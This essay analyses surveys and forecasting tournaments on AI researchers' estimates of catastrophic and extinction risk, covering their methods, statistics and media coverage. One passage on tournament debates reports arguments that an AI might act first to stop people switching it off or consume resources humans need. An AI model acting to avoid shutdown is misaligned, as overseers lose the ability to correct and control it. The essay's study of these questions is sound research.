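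In their preprint, Michael and colleagues suggested that these people might think the benefits of NLP outweigh a threat to civilisation. The peer-reviewed 2023 version adds another explanation, that many respondents did not take "plausible" to mean "likely". This explanation is simpler and makes the 36% less alarming. It also fits the AI Impacts surveys, in which about half of the net optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

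### What respondents had in mind

Each block of the questionnaire ended with a box for comments, and the catastrophe statement drew a lot of criticism. Some respondents thought it meant AI starting a nuclear war. A few called the idea ridiculous, saying that nobody would ever hand an AI system the "big red button". Others thought that an AI system used as only one indicator among several could make a mistake that led to disaster if relations between countries were tense enough.

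That second scenario involves weapons and a technical failure. It does not require a machine with its own goals, or one that escapes human control, which is the danger AI Impacts' control question covers. A researcher could worry about a faulty warning system, agree with the NLP statement, and still think the chance of losing control of AI is close to zero. Michael and colleagues did not ask how respondents thought a catastrophe might happen. They refer readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and two papers on accidents and unintended goals in AI for possible reasons, but the survey does not show how many respondents had those reasons in mind.

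Other commenters said they would have agreed if the bar had been lower than all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about the negative effects of AI. That is probably true, but it is no reason to raise the figure for catastrophe, because these commenters had considered a catastrophe of that size and did not agree that it was plausible.

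Other respondents objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, because people choose a system's training data, tests and uses. Someone with this view might disagree with the statement and still expect terrible consequences from AI. Comments were optional, so they show that respondents read the statement differently, but not how common each reading was.

Speed may have added to the confusion. The organisers told people to allow about 20 minutes for 32 opinions, 32 guesses and some questions about themselves, which leaves less than 20 seconds per answer. Michael and colleagues say respondents may have replaced a hard question with an easier one, such as whether AI will make the world strange fairly soon. They also suggest treating the answers as something between sincere beliefs and signals of which side a person is on. Every respondent saw the same strongly worded statement,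 with no reversed version for comparison, so the survey can't show how much the phrasing contributed.

### From the questionnaire to the headlines

The first of two waves of news coverage followed the preprint in 2022 and was fairly accurate. IFLScience reported that around a third of researchers believed AI could cause a catastrophe on a par with all-out nuclear war, described whom the survey had targeted, and noted that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. BroBible, an American entertainment site retelling a *New Scientist* article, gave the correct number of respondents, 327, but changed "this century" to "some day".

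The result drew more attention in April 2023, when Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report* included it. By then ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, and Fortune (2023) opened its article with the successes of 2022, including ChatGPT, before turning to experts' fears. But the respondents had answered about six months before ChatGPT's release. Fortune also described the 36% as not seeing AI's importance as positive, though most of them expected their own branch of AI to do good.

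Several outlets got the survey's origin or scope wrong. The Jerusalem Post attributed it to Stanford, which had only republished it. Koberg (2023), writing for Fox News, reported 36% of the respondents as 36% of the NLP research community. In a passage that Bausch (2023) quotes on his weblog, Samuel Bowman, one of the survey's organisers, wrongly gives the result as a share of all 480 people who completed the questionnaire. It covers only the 327 in the target group.

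Some news reports changed the claim itself, which matters more. IT-Online, a South African news site, passed on an announcement from the company Atlas VPN that more than a third of credible AI experts "believe that AI will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. But a respondent could weakly agree that such a catastrophe was plausible without believing that it would happen. The Jerusalem Post asked how AI could lead to a nuclear catastrophe and remarked that the survey did not exactly explain. No explanation was needed, because the survey mentioned nuclear war only as a measure of severity. Some of the researchers who took the survey misread it in the same way, so the journalists were not especially careless.

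Part of the trouble came from the paper's charts, where Michael and colleagues put the short label "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe" above the statement. The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which spread through the coverage of 2023, comes from that label. Respondents never saw the label, which leaves out the word "plausible". Anyone who read only the label, and not the full statement printed beneath it, would have come away with a stronger claim than the one researchers had judged.

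Readers also seldom saw the result alongside the rest of the survey. Futurism gave more context than most, mentioning that 73% of respondents expected revolutionary change, 57% saw progress towards AGI and only 41% wanted regulation. The last figure is a reason to doubt the alarm in the headlines, although respondents complained that the regulation statement was vague too.

No second round of the metasurvey seems to have appeared. The closest is *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025), which collected complete answers from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience. In that survey, 29% regarded current NLP systems as intelligent, and 16.2% saw building intelligent systems as a goal of their research. These figures don't update the 2022 results, because the questions and the mix of fields were different.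 Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that views on AGI and scaling might have shifted since their survey, and pointed to the release that year of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Views on catastrophe could have shifted too, but the mid-2022 figure is still the only one of its kind.

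## GovAI's surveys of machine-learning researchers

In autumn 2019 GovAI, then part of the University of Oxford, asked a new group of machine-learning researchers AI Impacts' oldest question about catastrophe. Their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2%, lower than in any AI Impacts round. In the same survey, 68% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Some researchers who thought disaster very unlikely must have wanted more safety research, so support for that research doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks disaster is.

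### One survey, two papers

GovAI invited everyone who had published at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts had used for its 2016 survey. It also invited all 352 people who had answered that survey, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the GovAI team had helped write up. In all, 524 people answered at least some of the questions.

The results of this one survey came out in two papers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports what respondents thought about safety research, institutions and military uses of AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports their forecasts and the probabilities they gave to good and bad outcomes. The papers are easily mistaken for reports of two surveys, partly because they give different response rates. *Forecasting AI Progress* divides the 524 replies by 2,652 invitations and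 gets 20%, while *Ethics and Governance* divides them by 3,030, a total that includes the people from 2016, and gets 17%. The 17% is probably right, because the description in *Ethics and Governance* implies that the 524 replies also include people from 2016.

GovAI checked for non-response bias more thoroughly than Müller and Bostrom had. Using public information, the team compared the people who replied with a random sample of 446 who did not. Respondents were more likely to be in academia (80% against 68%) and to be still working on a doctorate (33% against 20%). Their average h-index, which measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it, was lower (14 against 20). The two groups had similar shares of men and worked in similar parts of the world. GovAI saw no worrying bias in this, but the comparison covers only careers and backgrounds, so it can't show whether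 researchers concerned about AI were more likely to reply.

Not everyone answered every question. A technical error left some questions out of some of the surveys GovAI sent out, and it sent a corrected version in March 2020. The question about long-run outcomes was answered by 373 people, and the one about the priority of safety research by 284.

### The median of 2%

The long-run question had the same wording and five outcomes as AI Impacts' HLMI-value question. But GovAI defined HLMI differently for its new respondents, as machines that could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts defined it as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. GovAI showed that definition only to people who had taken the 2016 survey.

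| Outcome | AI Impacts 2016, median | GovAI 2019, median | GovAI 2019, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | – |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | – |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 7% |

On average, respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 59%. When AI Impacts repeated its version of the question in 2022, the median probability for "extremely bad" was again 5%, and the mean was 14%, twice the mean in GovAI's survey.

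The fall in the median from 5% to 2% could come from a small shift in opinion, since few people write 3% or 4%. The gap between the means of 7% and 14% is harder to dismiss. Even if the 2019 answers varied as much as the answers to AI Impacts' general question in 2023, which had a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error for 373 people would be about 1.2 points. Chance would then rarely move the mean by more than 2.4 points.

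One explanation is that researchers worried less in 2019 than they did three years later. Another is that GovAI's respondents were imagining weaker machines. The 2019 answers only weakly support the second explanation. Respondents who saw the more demanding definition were slightly less optimistic overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Those respondents had also taken the 2016 survey, and may have differed from the others in other ways.

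Those people provide a test that no AI Impacts round has matched, because 68 of them answered the long-run question in both years. To compare their answers, GovAI turned each person's five probabilities into one score:

score = 2 × P(extremely good) + P(on balance good) − P(on balance bad) − 2 × P(extremely bad)

The average score of these 68 people was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019, which counts somewhat against a general fall in worry. But the comparison could have missed a real fall in fear of the worst outcome. If everyone had moved three percentage points of probability from "extremely bad" to "neutral", the average would have risen by only 0.06, less than the comparison's standard error of 0.09.

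Among all respondents the score was 0.59, and *Forecasting AI Progress* concludes that researchers expect HLMI to be good for humanity on the whole. That conclusion depends on the scale, which treats human extinction as being as bad as "rapid growth in human flourishing" is good, and only twice as bad as an outcome that is "on balance bad". Many people would rate extinction as much worse. With the mean answers in the table, the score drops to zero if the worst outcome counts as about −10 instead of −2. A reader who thinks extinction is more than about five times as bad as flourishing is good would therefore conclude from the same answers that researchers expect HLMI to be bad on the whole.

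About 11% of respondents put all their probability on the two good outcomes, which the paper suggests may be overconfidence. The paper also describes the result at one point as "2% noting it could lead to human extinction", which mistakes the median probability for a share of respondents. At least half of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 2% or higher, so at least half thought extinction was possible.

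*Forecasting AI Progress* also tested whether people who expect HLMI sooner expect it to go worse. Among 289 respondents, it found no detectable relationship between the year by which a person gave HLMI a 50% chance and their score for long-run outcomes. The AI Impacts surveys suggest the same, but by comparing one year's respondents with another's rather than comparing individuals.

The paper also makes an early attempt to score researchers' forecasts. AI Impacts in 2016 and GovAI in 2019 both asked when AI would reach particular milestones, such as beating professional testers at all Atari games. The 2016 forecasts implied that AI would reach about four of them by the start of 2022, and it had reached two. The 2019 forecasts implied between one and two, and the actual number was one. Both results are within the range that chance allows, but for 2016 that range ran from one milestone to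 seven, so those forecasts could hardly have failed the test.

The 2016 respondents gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance by late 2033, and GovAI's respondents put the date at 2024. In March 2020, about half a year after GovAI's respondents answered, DeepMind announced a system that met it. They had expected a nearly finished result in their own field to take years longer. This is a reason not to rely heavily on a figure as precise as 2%, though it doesn't show that they underestimate the danger of AI, which is a different kind of question.

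### What researchers meant by safety research

GovAI asked respondents how much AI safety research should be prioritised "relative to today", for instance by industry, academia and governments. They had just read that such research aims to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what their operators intend. The examples given were making algorithms interpretable to humans, making systems cope with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and making sure a system does what its operator really wants.

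Of the 284 people who answered, 30% said "much more" and 38% said "more". Another 24% wanted about the same priority as now, 5% wanted less, and 3% didn't know.

This definition is very broad. It includes stopping a self-driving car from misreading a dirty road sign and making a medical system explain its diagnosis. Someone could therefore want more safety research without ever having thought about human extinction.

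In 2016, AI Impacts had defined safety research differently, as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, beyond any safety gained by making them more capable. Its examples included policy research and research on long-term existential risks. GovAI rewrote the definition after consulting safety researchers, and the new examples did not include existential risk.

| Survey | Share who wanted safety research to have more priority |
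|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 | 47% |
| GovAI 2019 | 68% |
| AI Impacts 2023 | about 70% |
| AI Impacts 2024 | 72% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the increase between 2016 and 2019 as significant growth, but they warn that the new definition may have produced it. The later AI Impacts rounds make it less likely that the definition explains the whole increase. DailyAI gives the 2023 figure as about 70%, and AI Impacts says that almost all the questions that year were identical to those of 2016. If that holds for this question too, support rose by more than twenty points with no change in wording. Support has changed little since 2019. The margin of error on GovAI's 68% is more than five points either way, so 68%, 70% and 72% may all reflect the same level of support.

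The rise is also more striking because the question was worded "relative to today". The amount of safety work had grown, so if researchers had kept a fixed idea of how much there should be, fewer of them would have asked for more.

TIME's short profile of the survey's leader, *Katja Grace*, still overstates the result when it says that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the 2023 round, about three in ten did not say it should have more priority than it had. Most of them may well have been content with the existing level, as in GovAI's survey, where only 15 of the 284 wanted less.

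### Wanting safety work without expecting disaster

Support for safety research has not risen and fallen with fear of catastrophe, as it would have if it followed directly from that fear. Between 2016 and 2019, support rose from 47% to 68%, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 5% to 2%. By 2023, support was about 70% and the median on the same question was back at 5%.

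Those comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the individuals who gave high probabilities were the ones who wanted more safety work. Neither of GovAI's papers seems to report this, though the team had both answers from some of the same people. Zhang and colleagues had promised confidentiality to a small professional community and did not release the full data, so outsiders can't work it out.

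The published percentages do set a minimum for the overlap, however. At least half of respondents gave the worst outcome a 2% chance or less, and 68% wanted safety research to have more priority. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least 18% of respondents held both views. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 72% wanted more priority and 49% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 10%, so at least 21% did both. The true overlaps could be much larger. Worried people might still be more likely to support giving safety research more priority, but some people who are less worried clearly support it too.

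A researcher can consistently think that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction and still want more safety research, as long as she thinks that extinction is possible, that the work would help a little, and that too little of it is being done. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and believes that doubling the amount of safety research would remove a tenth of that risk. The extra research would then cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving eight million lives on average, which would be worth almost any amount the research could cost.

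A researcher could also consistently give extinction a 30% chance without favoring more safety research. She might believe that such research does not work, or that it mostly helps companies build stronger systems sooner, and prefer to stop building them. She might also fear what people will do with AI, since research that makes a system obey its operator does little to stop an operator who intends harm.

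The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, sees an apparent contradiction between the chances of extinction that respondents gave in the 2023 round and how concerned they said they were about AI, and adds that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify "extreme" concern. This is a fair challenge, but respondents may not hold their probabilities very firmly, or they may treat an unlikely disaster as less pressing than a likely but minor problem. In either case, it is risky to infer the probability someone would give from how concerned they say they are.

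The question about safety research also did not mention where the money or people would come from, so respondents gave up nothing by asking for more. Support was somewhat lower when GovAI did mention a drawback. It asked whether research institutions should hold a serious discussion, lasting at least an hour, about the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm, taking into account drawbacks such as the use of researchers' time. In response, 59% agreed and about a third disagreed. People who wanted more priority for safety research were more likely to agree, so the two answers probably reflect the same attitude towards caution. However, the question covered any harm, from a biased hiring tool to something much worse.

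Respondents' ratings of 13 problems that companies and governments might need to manage over the next ten years give a slightly clearer idea of what they had in mind. The scale ran from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Bias in criminal justice came first at 2.59, followed by the safety of self-driving vehicles at 2.58. Preventing failures of critical systems, such as a power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash, was third at 2.57. The item closest to the fear of losing control, making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", scored 2.35. Extinction was not on the list, so the large accidents that respondents rated as important were ones humanity would survive.

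Men were less supportive of safety research than other respondents, by about half a point on the five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". Women in the NLP metasurvey were likewise more inclined to find a catastrophe plausible. Respondents who knew safety research well were slightly more supportive of it, but chance could explain the difference.

Optimism about HLMI did not come with much trust in the companies building it. GovAI asked how far respondents would trust various organisations to act in the public's best interests if they could strongly shape advanced AI. On a scale from 0 to 3, technology companies averaged 0.98, just under the score for "not too much trust". OpenAI scored highest among them at 1.50 and Facebook lowest among the American ones at 0.58, while non-governmental scientific organisations scored 2.12. Researchers could distrust the companies and still expect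 a good outcome if they thought that governments, scientists or the technology itself would prevent the worst, but GovAI's papers don't report which of these explanations applies.

### The 2023 survey on safety practices

In spring 2023, GovAI asked specialists what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to reduce its risks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied (55%). About half of the respondents worked at such companies, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations.

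Respondents read up to 50 statements and rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% agreed with a given statement and fewer than 5% disagreed.

| What the companies should do | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks of powerful models before releasing them | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have outside parties audit models before release | 1.8 |
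| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| State publicly how they see the risks of AGI and how much risk they will accept | 1.4 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.1 |
| Avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other companies before releasing powerful models | 0.4 |

For the first three of these, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat. Schuett and colleagues did not ask how likely a catastrophe was, and the answers can't be used to work it out, so this agreement doesn't show that nearly all the respondents were alarmed. A person who puts the chance at 0.5% and a person who puts it at 50% can both want a company to test its product before selling it.

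The statement about pausing comes closest to a view on catastrophe, but it is conditional. Someone can strongly support a pause if dangerous capabilities appear and still think it very unlikely that they ever will. In defining AGI, Schuett and colleagues also say they make no claim about when, or whether, anyone will build it.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. Some respondents may have thought a practice should start immediately, and others only when AGI was close. Respondents also did not have to give reasons, so those who supported outside audits may have feared extinction, worried about ordinary product faults, or wanted competitors inspected.

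Respondents from the AGI companies agreed with the practices more on average (1.54) than those from universities (1.16) or from think tanks and non-profits (1.36). Schuett and colleagues suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treats 2,285 ratings from only 51 people as independent. Company respondents supported pausing less than everyone else did (1.4 against 1.9), though that difference could be due to chance.

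The sample is also very different from the 2019 sample of conference authors. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, and say they probably favoured experts they already knew. The 33 respondents who let GovAI publish their names include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Toby Ord, who have both written books about the dangers of advanced AI. This group might well have given higher probabilities of catastrophe than machine-learning researchers in general. Some respondents evidently thought that such estimates were missing, because one of the practices they suggested adding to the questionnaire's list was that the companies should produce realistic models of catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

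## Domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave specialists and superforecasters months to estimate the chance of disaster, debate their forecasts and revise them. The median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 12%, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%.

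Haste can't explain the gap. One participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, while respondents to the NLP metasurvey had less than 20 seconds per answer. The two groups finished the tournament nearly as far apart as they had started, which suggests that people don't disagree about AI catastrophe mainly because they have thought or talked about it too little.

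### How the institute recruited 169 forecasters

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. A companion post on the AI results, by Rose Hadshar and the institute, mistakenly swaps the two numbers. Its own table includes answers from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 it reports as taking part.

To find experts, the institute contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments, and university and company research laboratories. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently sorted them by publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and the institute offered places to those with the most expertise. The 80 it chose included 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear war, 9 on climate, and 15 generalists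 who studied long-run risks to humanity.

In the tournament's results, who counts as a "domain expert" depends on the question. On AI questions, the term covers only the AI experts, and a specialist in nuclear war counts as a non-domain expert.

The institute's experts ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories to graduate students in synthetic biology and researchers at think tanks. In the previous year, 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, was unimpressed by the experts he met. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

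About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. Attending a meetup doesn't make someone a member, but many of these people had probably heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction from people who took it seriously. The 42% covers all 80 experts, so the share among the 32 AI experts could be higher or lower. The institute warns that the experts who signed up are not a representative sample of their fields.

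### Four stages of forecasting and argument

The tournament had 59 questions. Some concerned the next two years and others the rest of the century.

Participants first made forecasts alone, which gave the institute a record of their views before they heard anyone else's arguments. They then discussed the questions in teams, and each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. Superforecasters and experts began trying to persuade one another only later, when teams exchanged views. Final forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

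The institute assigned each participant at least 15 questions to concentrate on and encouraged them to consider more. McCluskey thought this spread the discussion too thinly. He would have preferred to drop most of the 59 questions and argue about a few points that the rest depended on, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

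Forecasting tournaments often pay people by a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster expects the best result if she reports exactly what she believes. A common one charges a penalty equal to the square of the error:

penalty = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability she states, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the true chance is q, she expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

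This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody will be around to pay or collect if x turns out to be 1. A forecaster who cares only about money should therefore answer 0%. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who said 3% incurs a penalty of 0.0009 and someone who said 0.38% incurs a penalty of about 0.00001, a difference too small to motivate anyone. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find.

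For deadlines after 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions were closest scored highest. Suppose a participant puts the chance of extinction at 8%, and guesses that superforecasters will typically say 1% and experts 4%. Her score depends on how close those two guesses are to the groups' actual answers. Her own 8% doesn't affect her score, so she has no financial reason to hide it.

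The theory behind reciprocal scoring is that if the other forecasters are careful and honest, the best way to predict their conclusions is to work out what the evidence supports. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is encouraging, but such a test can only use questions whose answers become known. If most forecasters share a mistaken view about the distant future of AI, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the mistake.

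The institute also offered prizes for well-argued explanations, especially those that improved other people's forecasts, and for accurate forecasts of nearer-term events, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. One participant also mentions being paid just for continuing to take part.

These incentives probably don't explain why the two groups disagreed. As Astral Codex Ten points out, most of the money was for things other than predicting extinction, and at probabilities this low nobody could gain much by lowering an answer from 3% to 0.4%.

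### What the groups predicted

Hadshar's post gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI by three dates. Thirty AI experts answered the catastrophe questions, 29 answered the extinction questions, and 88 superforecasters answered both. The last column shows how many times higher the experts' median was than the superforecasters'.

| Event caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
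|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The gap between the groups was largest for 2100 in percentage points, but largest for 2030 in relative terms. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million and the domain experts' was one in 5,000, and few people have much practice in telling such small probabilities apart.

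The experts' median probability of catastrophe was four times their median for extinction, and the superforecasters' was nearly six times theirs. Neither event includes the permanent loss of human control, which AI Impacts counts together with extinction, so someone who fears that outcome could give a high probability in the AI Impacts survey and a low one in the tournament.

The experts' 3% is easy to confuse with two other figures, both 6%. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause was 20%, while the superforecasters' medians were 1% for extinction and 9% for catastrophe. The other 6% comes from a post-tournament survey in which the institute told participants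 to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

Experts in other fields seem to have shared much of the AI experts' outlook, at least about timing. In the same follow-up survey, the institute asked about *transformative AI*, which it defined as AI under which world output in some year is more than 15% above the highest level of any earlier year. The median chance of this by 2070 was 15% for the 23 AI experts who replied, 16% for all 58 experts and 3.8% for 78 superforecasters. These opinions can't have been very firm, because the AI experts also gave a median chance of only 5% that world output would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, which is nearly the same event with thirty more years to happen.

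Williams writes that the institute also asked college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, some of the questions. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when they answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds, so the survey gives no stable public estimate to compare with the other groups' medians.

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was more likely to cause human extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, while an AI could deliberately hunt survivors down.

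Even so, the superforecasters wanted to spend a lot on reducing AI risk. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide three resources among different risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of those risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded at present, even if it deserved less than nuclear risk in total. In GovAI's 2019 survey, too, people could want more work on a danger they thought unlikely.

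### The spread behind the medians

Individual answers in each group ranged over several orders of magnitude. One participant later said he put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%. Another remembers a teammate saying that no such disaster could happen unless God decided to end the world.

The answers are so spread out that the choice between a median and a mean matters even more than in the AI Impacts surveys. Suppose nine forecasters give 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 25%. The median is 0.4% and the mean is 4.4%, eleven times as high. Changing the four lowest answers to zero would leave the median the same and barely lower the mean, even though the highest of the four is a thousand times the lowest.

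The institute mostly reports medians, which limit the effect of careless answers. One tournament participant noticed teammates who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and one who forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live.

A median can look precise even when individual forecasts differ widely. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the median's 95% confidence interval was only about twice the lower end for the superforecasters, and about three times for the domain experts. The interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people. Its width depends on how tightly the answers cluster near the middle, rather than on how extreme the outlying answers are. For 29 AI experts, the median is the fifteenth answer in order. If they were a random sample, the median of the wider group they came from would lie between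 the tenth and twentieth answers about 94% of the time. But the institute picked them from volunteers, and confidence intervals don't account for that.

Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave noticeably lower estimates. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
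| Top-scoring AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |

If people who are good at predicting other forecasters also tend to be good at predicting the world, the lower figures deserve more weight. But the five experts are a very small sample, and their median is one person's answer. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar mentions that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, which would help them guess each other's answers without making them better at judging AI.

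The link between high scores and low estimates may also have a simpler explanation. People tend to assume that others think as they do. If two experts both assume that most people agree with them, one who puts the risk at 0.3% will come very close to the superforecasters' median, while one who puts it at 20% will miss it badly. The first will score better regardless of which of them is right about AI.

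### What the teams argued about

According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' written explanations, much of the argument was about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. Sceptics thought that making models larger might stop producing gains, so progress would need new breakthroughs. They also pointed to the poor record of earlier forecasts about advanced AI. Others replied that recent progress had been impressive and faster than forecasters had predicted.

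The other main dispute was over how an AI could kill so many people. Sceptics said the logistics would be extremely difficult and people would defend themselves. They also argued that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing the millions who live in very remote places. Those who were more worried listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that don't exist yet, and added that an AI might only have to succeed once. The argument about remote places applies mainly to extinction, since an AI could leave those people alone and still kill far more than a tenth of humanity. This may partly explain why the extinction estimates were so much lower.

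Teams also disagreed about why an AI would do such a thing. Some participants said that AI systems would have no ill will, or would look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Others replied that even without ill will, an AI might act first to stop people from switching it off, or use up resources that humans need to live, or several AIs might fight one another and kill people in the process.

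Some of the optimism depended on what people would do in the meantime. Optimists expected AI safety research to keep growing, perhaps with help from AI itself, and thought the risk of handing critical systems over to AI would be so obvious that nobody would do it. Pessimists thought that safety work was falling behind, and that people would hand over those systems anyway because AI would run them much more efficiently. In 2022 there was little evidence to settle these disagreements.

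### Why the groups did not converge

The institute had expected argument to bring the forecasts closer together. On the questions where the groups had disagreed most at the start, including extinction from AI by 2100, they disagreed nearly as much at the end. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The institute's full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), treats this as the most puzzling result of the tournament, because participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another and exchanged millions of words.

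Some of the reasons may be mundane. One participant says that people had been working for months by the time the superforecasters and experts met, and that posting on the forum was no longer compulsory, as it had been in the first team stage. Another remembers that his team had about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames, that notes were written hastily, and that replies took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. McCluskey thought the discussion produced very little after the first couple of weeks.

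Experts also had a higher dropout rate than superforecasters, 51% compared with 19%. If the 51% is a share of the 80 experts, only about 39 stayed to the end. The medians for AI include 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, so they very likely contain forecasts from people who left before the debate ended and had no chance to revise them.

But the groups also disagreed about substance, though this disagreement had little to do with the next few years of AI progress. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the institute says that the groups differed little or not at all in their forecasts of how well AI would do by 2030 on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

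The institute's follow-up survey helps show whether the groups disagreed about the arrival of AGI or about what would happen afterwards. It described AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. The first row below gives the tournament medians for only the people who answered the follow-up, so they are lower than the full groups' medians of 3% and 0.38%.

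| Chance of extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with nothing assumed | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

The wording of the questions casts doubt on Hadshar's conclusion that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of AI extinction risk, from 0.225% to 1%, once they assume AGI. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, but the follow-up question, as Hadshar gives it, was about human extinction with no cause specified. Without assuming AGI, the superforecasters had already given extinction from any cause a 1% chance by 2100, and the domain experts had given it 6%. These match the medians in the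 second row. If respondents took the follow-up question literally, assuming AGI may not have changed their estimates. If they took it to mean extinction caused by AI, the assumption narrowed the gap between the two groups from about ninefold to sixfold.

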